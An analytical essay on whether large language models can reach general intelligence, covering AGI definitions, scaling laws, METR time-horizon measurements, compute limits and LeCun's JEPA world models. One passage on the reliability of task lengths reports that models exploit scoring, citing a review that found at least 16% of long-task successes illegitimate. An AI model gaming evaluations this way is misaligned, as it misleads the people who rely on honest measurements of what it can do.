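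In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale that rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. The scale has five levels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). A Competent general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an Expert one beats 90% of skilled adults. The researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging as a general system and found the best LLMs competent only in narrower tasks. A forecast that uses this scale has to name a level, since a system could reach the Competent level of general intelligence years before the Expert level.

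Economic definitions measure AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 splits this into breadth, superiority to humans and autonomy, and notes that it does not require consciousness or humanlike thought. But "most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Much paid work is also physical. Elon Musk avoided this problem by forecasting only that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027.

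For a while, OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft depended on its definition of AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) describes how, under an agreement of October 2025, the payments would stop once an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, evidently to avoid a dispute over the definition. Revenue sharing will now end in 2030 and Microsoft's licence in 2032. According to press reports cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, the companies had also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. That would have been easier to check, but a company could reach it without AGI, for example by selling phones.

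The newest results on practical work come from GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists its scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer; 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office processes. None of these figures measures a share of the economy, but they suggest that in September 2026 the model still failed at too many ordinary office tasks to meet OpenAI's definition comfortably.

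The definitions disagree largely about which tasks count and how much each one counts. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and the choice of distribution can change whether a system counts as general. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 10% of manual ones. It scores 86.5% if nine tasks in ten are desk tasks, but 52.5% if only half are.

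### The claim that it has already arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that OpenAI made no official declaration. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was the announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept.

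The most striking evidence for the claim was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. Astra got that score on a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and it scored 62.7% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI (Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) covered the dispute). Within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society warned that what several systems can do between them is not evidence that one of them can do it all, and that seems right here.

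Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because LLMs could do many things that nobody had trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the early LLMs were general but not very good. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict text well, so he thinks learning language prepares it for all other tasks. Language is separate from other abilities in the human brain, since people who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas thinks LLMs have no such separation.

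If generality at any level counts as general intelligence, the claim that large language models are insufficient for it has been false since at least 2023. But LeCun could accept all of Agüera y Arcas's examples, because he is talking about human-level ability, so the two disagree mainly about what "general intelligence" means. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, uses a third standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than the entire internet.

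Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, for the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. LLMs arguably meet this definition. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same statistics to LLMs, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. For 19 models and five benchmarks, a single number per model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, against 40 to 60% in people. Krakauer acknowledges that part of this pattern arises because later models are better than earlier ones at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, although he had only four of the newer models. The correlation is not evidence that LLMs match people, or that they don't, because models that were bad at everything could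 show it too.

### Whether humans are general

"I hate that term," LeCun said of AGI at Columbia University in October 2024 (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He thinks humans are highly specialised and don't notice it because they can only think of the problems they are able to think of.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to illustrate the point. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player in history, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. He is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and recognising things. These skills seem simple only because everyone has them.

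Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with Hassabis. No finite system can be best at everything, but Hassabis argued that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports the claim about the fraction. Ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the number of rules that assign a yes or no to each combination has 309 digits. But almost all of those rules are random lists of answers, and being unable to learn them is hardly a serious limitation. Hassabis could accept the arithmetic and still say that people are general across the problems anyone would want to solve.

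Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything they do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They reject OpenAI's definition because nobody could test a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. Their proposal has a similar weakness, because they don't specify which tasks count as useful, so an examiner would still have to choose some.

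The argument over the word "general" makes little difference to the dispute about LLMs. LeCun believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, whatever people call it, and the claim that LLMs are insufficient can be stated in terms of human-level ability.

### Whether any machine could do it

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that no machine will ever have general intelligence. If they are right, LLMs, LeCun's world models and Sutton's learners are all insufficient, so the argument gives no reason to switch from one to another. Displacement would still be possible, because a better machine could replace LLMs without being generally intelligent.

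Landgrebe and Smith reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a person in a changing environment. Their main technical idea is non-ergodicity, which here means that the average over many cases is a poor guide to how any one case develops over time. They illustrate it with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, but a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. Over a long game, almost everyone's money shrinks towards zero while a few lucky players pull up the average. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a stronger sense, since each conversation creates contexts that did not exist before. Machine learning relies on future cases resembling the training data,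 and they conclude that this will never hold for human behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is based on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that these theorems assume a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs and do not show that training will find the right network. The second is that brains are physical and a computer can simulate any physical system. They accept that brains are purely physical but point out that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure.

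This second answer is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers do not plan to do that. A machine can match what people do without working as they do, just as engineers designed aircraft without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, and cite the way drugs and mental illness disrupt thinking. But evidence of how brains fail does not show that every intelligent system needs the same parts.

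The argument from non-ergodicity has a similar gap. If the future differs from the training data, statistical theory cannot guarantee that a model will do well, but that does not mean the model will fail. People also learn from a limited past in a changing world without any guarantee, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that people cope. They would reply that a brain, unlike a computer, does not have to run a mathematical model. But then they need to show that no such model could be good enough, and their argument mostly shows that none could be complete.

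They concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that LLMs are very effective in programming when people review the output carefully. They also predict that machines will fail on token sequences that are absent from their training material. The evidence was already against this prediction when their paper appeared in October 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test systems in unfamiliar environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of its levels. OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem was also new, so it cannot have been in the training data.

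## The argument that scaling language models is enough

Amodei and others who expect LLMs to reach general intelligence start from a long run of success. Since 2018, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them for longer, and nobody has yet found the point at which this stops working. The argument that it will carry on that far has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, or compute.
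2. Lower error, combined with more reinforcement learning, gives a model broader abilities.
3. Compute, data and money can keep growing until at least January 2030, when LeCun's deadline runs out.
4. The abilities that models still lack will come from more of the same training.

The evidence gets weaker from the top of the list to the bottom. The effect of a failure also depends on where in the list it occurs. A shortage of money would only delay general intelligence, whereas LeCun thinks no amount of money would get LLMs there.

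### How error falls with scale

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's average error in predicting the next token fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or compute. Some of these curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in 2022. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times the parameters and was trained on much less text.

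Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average penalty per token on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text, because nobody can be sure which word comes next. A/N^a is the extra penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra penalty for too little training text. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

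For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the last two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the total is about 1.81. This takes about a hundred times as much compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The model's typical probability for the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from about 14% to 16%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would raise it to 17%, and under the formula no model could exceed 18%.

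The formula's exact constants are open to question. The research group Epoch AI refitted it in 2024 and put E nearer 1.82. Nobody seriously disputes the general shape, though. Supporters of scaling can point out that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error, and critics can reply that this lowers the total by only 6%. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a penalty of 1.81 can do that a model with 1.94 cannot.

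It also covers only pretraining, and developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought as well. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as compute for either purpose increased. Each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, accuracy rose by a roughly similar number of points. These trends are much less well established than the pretraining laws.

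### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

To find out whether scale brings useful abilities, researchers need a measure with no maximum score for models to reach. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured as the time a skilled person needs.

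METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. It pays professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent built on the model then attempts each task, typically six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds halve each time task length doubles, it would complete half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

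METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

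GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March this guess already looked too cautious. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

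The growth has been roughly exponential, and faster in recent years. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196. The Information reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update, which is a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to about 600 hours by January 2028 and about 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work, by January 2030. Nobody could time people on tasks that long, so the measure will become unusable before LeCun's deadline even if the models keep improving.

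### How far to trust the task lengths

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look the same on METR's chart. METR also had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

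The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the timings could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would affect every model equally, so it would shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

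The chart is also least reliable for the longest tasks. Before the November update, METR warned that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Models can also exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a review found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs METR's software had scored as successes were illegitimate.

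A more serious reason for doubt is that METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and it acknowledges that most paid work is messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. The people METR timed also lacked an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task in its collection is one that takes a newcomer two hours.

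OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rare comparison with real work. It estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These tasks are still much shorter than a working week. Success also varied widely with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

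The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the difference by estimating METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be smaller.

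Even a 33-fold gap would not refute the argument for scaling. It is about five doublings, so if messy work improved at METR's latest rate, it would lag the benchmark by only a year and a half. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, however, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and a longer comparison favors the models. In October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at March's success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The evidence supports fast progress in real programming and research work, though at a much lower level than METR's chart suggests. It does not settle whether the length of tasks that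 models can complete reliably is growing as quickly.

### Compute, money and text

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that total capacity in January 2026 equaled that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, and drew over 10 gigawatts.

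The largest data centres have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100 equivalents. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under four years, compared with five at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year. A single site can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of all the chips, so the slower rate is probably the better guide over a long period. If general intelligence requires two more hundredfold increases, hardware growth will not provide them by 2030.

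Companies may run short of money for scaling before they run short of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding, and they can borrow only while lenders expect the revenue to follow.

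Developers can get more from each chip than the hardware figures suggest, because efficiency is improving. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. But the rate at which an old result gets cheaper is weak evidence of what a new one will cost.

The supply of text looks like the hardest limit on scaling. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun said at Davos that 20 to 30 trillion tokens was close to all of it, perhaps because he was counting only text good enough to use. Under Hoffmann's formula, the shortage looks mild. With 300 trillion tokens, the term for too little text falls to 0.036, so an enormous model would have a penalty of about 1.73, close to the floor of 1.69. This calculation extends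 the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to and assumes that all the text is equally good. If it is even roughly right, the larger concern is that models could predict text almost perfectly and still fall short of general intelligence.

Reinforcement learning needs little new text, but it becomes expensive to scale up. When it took 1% of a training budget, a developer could do ten times as much of it and raise the total bill by 9%. Once it takes half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August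 2025. Greenblatt found instead that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far larger than GPT-4's.

### Whether the remaining gaps need new ideas

The premise that more training will supply the missing abilities has the least evidence. Reinforcement learning has helped most in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not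 surprised by the results. These are only two tasks, and a defender of scaling can reply that models were once very bad at programming too. But models could be trained to program because code can be tested automatically, and nobody has an automatic test for whether a research idea is good.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that LLMs reason deeply only in mathematics and programming because those fields already have exact concepts and rules for combining them. In medicine or law, they argue, training a model on more text teaches it vocabulary and facts but not the underlying structure. They propose writing the structure down first, for instance as a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug acts on which enzyme. A program can follow several links in the graph to generate questions with known answers, and use them to train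 a small specialist model. Another small model would then split up each user's question and send the parts to the right specialists. They expect this to use far less energy than one giant model, because only the relevant specialists run.

Their diagnosis fits METR's results, but their remedy does less to support the claim that LLMs will become obsolete, because the specialists would themselves be language models, of perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters. They propose replacing giant LLMs with many small ones, and success would not confirm LeCun's date or his preference for world models. The proposal also depends on people being able to write down the concepts of a field, which is easier for drug interactions than for judging whether an experiment is worth doing. A large laboratory could also use the same graphs to train a large model. That would add a new source of rewards to the existing method,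 which is roughly what defenders of scaling expect.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling carry particular weight because he did so much to establish it. He was an author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the boom in neural networks, and was chief scientist at OpenAI until 2024. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research after that, give or take a few years. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests but had so little economic effect, and he called their ability to generalise inadequate. He also believed, based on posts on Twitter, that companies already used more compute for reinforcement learning than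 for pretraining, with relatively little learning in return. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, whose prospects depend on research mattering more than scale, so he has a stake in this view, as Amodei has in the opposite one.

LLMs have improved more in the year since then than Sutskever's remarks suggested. The best measured horizon has risen roughly eightfold, from about five hours to about a working week, without a hundredfold increase in hardware, although METR changed its tasks in between. Sutskever could reply that the gain came from research into better training and was mostly in checkable work, where he had already granted that models look good. Much therefore depends on whether better training counts as scaling, as it does for Amodei, or as a new idea. Sutskever and Amodei could also both be right if LLMs do the research that Sutskever thinks is necessary. Newsroom America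 mentions an earlier METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models, though they also had less financial stake in the answer than the laboratories did. The report came out in the same month as METR's first chart, when the best horizon was about an hour, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. The question's wording is a bigger problem than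 its date, because "current AI approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything the laboratories now do, including reinforcement learning and agents with tools. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore have given opposite answers.

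## The argument that text cannot teach the physical world

LeCun thinks training on text can never supply an understanding of the physical world, whereas defenders of scaling expect more training to supply whatever LLMs still lack. He argues that human-level intelligence requires knowing how objects behave and what actions do to them, and that text contains too little information to teach this. Video contains enough, but in his view the method that works so well on text fails on video. He concludes that developers need another kind of network, which predicts events in an abstract form and uses the predictions to plan.

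The argument depends more on the claim about video than on the claim about text, though the claim about video gets less attention. If text conveys little about the physical world but the usual method works on video, LLM developers can add video to the training data and keep the same approach.

### Counting bytes

LeCun supports the claim about text with a calculation, which the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* records in full. A large LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three bytes to store:

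30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes

That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. For the child, he starts from the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres each. He assumes that a fibre carries one byte per second, so two eyes deliver 2 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

2 × 10⁶ bytes per second × 57.6 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

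The totals are about equal, so a small child has taken in as much data as the largest LLMs.

The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre, which LeCun has changed. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that the text amounts to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the LLM. Ten months later the ratio was about one, but he drew the same conclusion. The number of waking hours matters less. His figure of 16,000 hours averages only 11 a day, while *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) puts a five-year-old's total at 99 million seconds, or about 27,600 hours. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a version of his September 2026 lecture, gives 60,000 hours by the age of four, presumably by mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.

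### What the comparison leaves out

A byte from the eye is less informative than a byte of text. In the same lecture, LeCun said that a person would need 400,000 years to read an LLM's training text. By his figures, a child staring at a blank wall receives as many bytes in an hour as a reader does in about thirty years.

Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun, suggesting that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the world. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate description of what people perceive, and that someone building a thing out of wood uses mental images that have little to do with words. He also argues that the repetition in video is useful, because a network needs redundancy to learn by prediction, an answer that *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) copied into a set of notes. If one frame had no bearing on the next,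 there would be nothing to learn. This is a good defence of video as training data, but it also means that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from them.

The child's experience looks much smaller when counted in images instead of bytes. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* estimates that a five-year-old has seen between 11 and 85 million images, after allowing for glances that show nearly the same thing. BiT-M, one of the image-recognition networks in its comparison, trained on 14 million images and went through them 30 times.

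People who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence does not require 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. LeCun allowed for this at Davos by adding that the information could come through touch. However, he calculated his 2 megabytes a second by counting fibres in the optic nerve, and he gave no figure for touch. The intelligence of blind people also doesn't show that text is enough, because a blind child still handles cups, hears them break and walks into tables.

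The amount of data also doesn't explain the child's advantage. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun helped build at Meta, trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in his example has been awake, but it doesn't understand the world as a four-year-old does. In 2021, *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* estimated that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of natural video to recognise objects as well as people do. There is a similar gap in language. A small model in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) learned fairly good grammar only after the equivalent of 230 billion words, about 2,300 times what a child hears by the age of 13. The paper treats this as a rough illustration, since children also see, touch and talk back. Children seem to learn far more from each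 byte of sight or language, which suggests that the method of learning matters more than the amount of data. LeCun would probably agree, since he is trying to invent a better method.

These objections do not refute a more modest version of the claim about text. People write down only a little of what they know about objects, and they rarely record details such as how far a mug slides when nudged. A network can also predict text well without learning what the text describes. Huxiu describes a 2024 experiment that trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two addresses but did badly when asked for a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map.

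But leading LLMs no longer train on text alone. LeCun told Fridman that the vision added to LLMs was a hack, and pointed out that developers had not trained those models on video. Models such as Kimi K3 now take in video. If he is right about text, his argument rules out text-only models, which the leading laboratories have mostly stopped building.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun says LLMs work because the options for the next token can be listed. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens outputs 100,000 probabilities. But the number of possible colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 470,000 digits, so no computer could store a probability for each picture.

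This cannot be the whole explanation, because there are also too many possible texts to list. With the same vocabulary, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an LLM handles them by predicting one token at a time. A network can likewise predict a picture one patch at a time. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun acknowledges that many people have tried this and says that it doesn't work very well.

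His better reason is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it cannot predict the weave of the carpet. Training on pixels penalises it for every thread it gets wrong, even though the threads don't matter to someone crossing the room. If the penalty is the squared error, uncertainty also blurs the prediction. When a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the two pictures, which shows a faint ball on each side.

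LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn from video by predicting pixels, and had failed completely. They had also trained networks to restore missing patches of images. The same networks learned much more useful features from images with written descriptions, so the problem was the training task rather than the network's design.

Since then, models that generate video have become much better. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that produces up to a minute of high-resolution, three-dimensionally consistent video, and the company finds that it improves with more compute. LeCun objects in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that such systems fill in what they cannot predict with plausible invented details. That is true, but an LLM does much the same when it picks one of several likely words. A model is useful for planning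 if the future it invents is right about the consequences of an action.

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 trained on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, built a model of the game, and practised inside that model by trial and error. It could then mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a landscape that is different each time. Its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, explains in an article republished by Huxiu that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space, so its approach is closer to LeCun's than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. Minecraft is simpler than a real kitchen, but the strong claim that learning to predict pixels cannot produce a usable world model now looks wrong.

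A weaker claim, that predicting pixels is wasteful, has better support. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes for a similar system that generates pixels. A fifteenfold difference in planning time could decide which systems companies use, even if both work.

Atlas and Dreamer 4 are not LLMs, since both learned mainly from images and video. Their developers call them world models, a term that Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, calls one of the most overloaded in AI (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). If generators like these replaced LLMs, LeCun would be right that LLMs would be displaced but wrong about the cause.

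### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next picture instead of the picture itself. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes the version used for control.

An encoder E turns the current observation o, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor P takes this embedding and a possible action a, and outputs the embedding it expects next. In training, the encoder also processes the observation that really followed, and the penalty is the squared distance between the two embeddings, plus a term explained below:

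penalty = ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o_next)‖² + λR

The system never has to draw the carpet. If the weave is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the penalty by leaving it out.

The encoder could lower the penalty further by leaving out everything. If it gave every image the same embedding, the predictor would always be right but would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The term R is meant to prevent it, and λ sets the strength of that term. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small JEPA for control, uses a method called SIGReg. It measures a batch of embeddings along many random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along any direction do not spread out in a bell curve. Identical embeddings would all fall on one point and receive a large penalty. V-JEPA 2 instead prevents collapse by taking its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the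 first.

To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and predicts the results of possible actions. Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder reduces each image to one number, a cup's distance along a table in centimetres. The cup is at 10 and the goal is 30. The predictor outputs 18 for a gentle push, 29 for a firm one and 41 for a hard one. The squared distances from the goal are 144, 1 and 121, so the system chooses the firm push. After the push, it observes the cup's actual position and plans again. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and real plans chain several predictions, each starting from the one before.

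An LLM can also consider several courses of action by writing them out. But a JEPA is trained directly to predict what follows from an action, and the planner can search for the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

### V-JEPA 2 and the newest results

The largest public demonstration is still V-JEPA 2, a model built at Meta and described in a paper LeCun co-authored (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). Its encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of videos. With a small classifier on top, it reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising what people do with objects. On a test of anticipating the next action in a kitchen, its five best guesses included the right one 39.7% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model.

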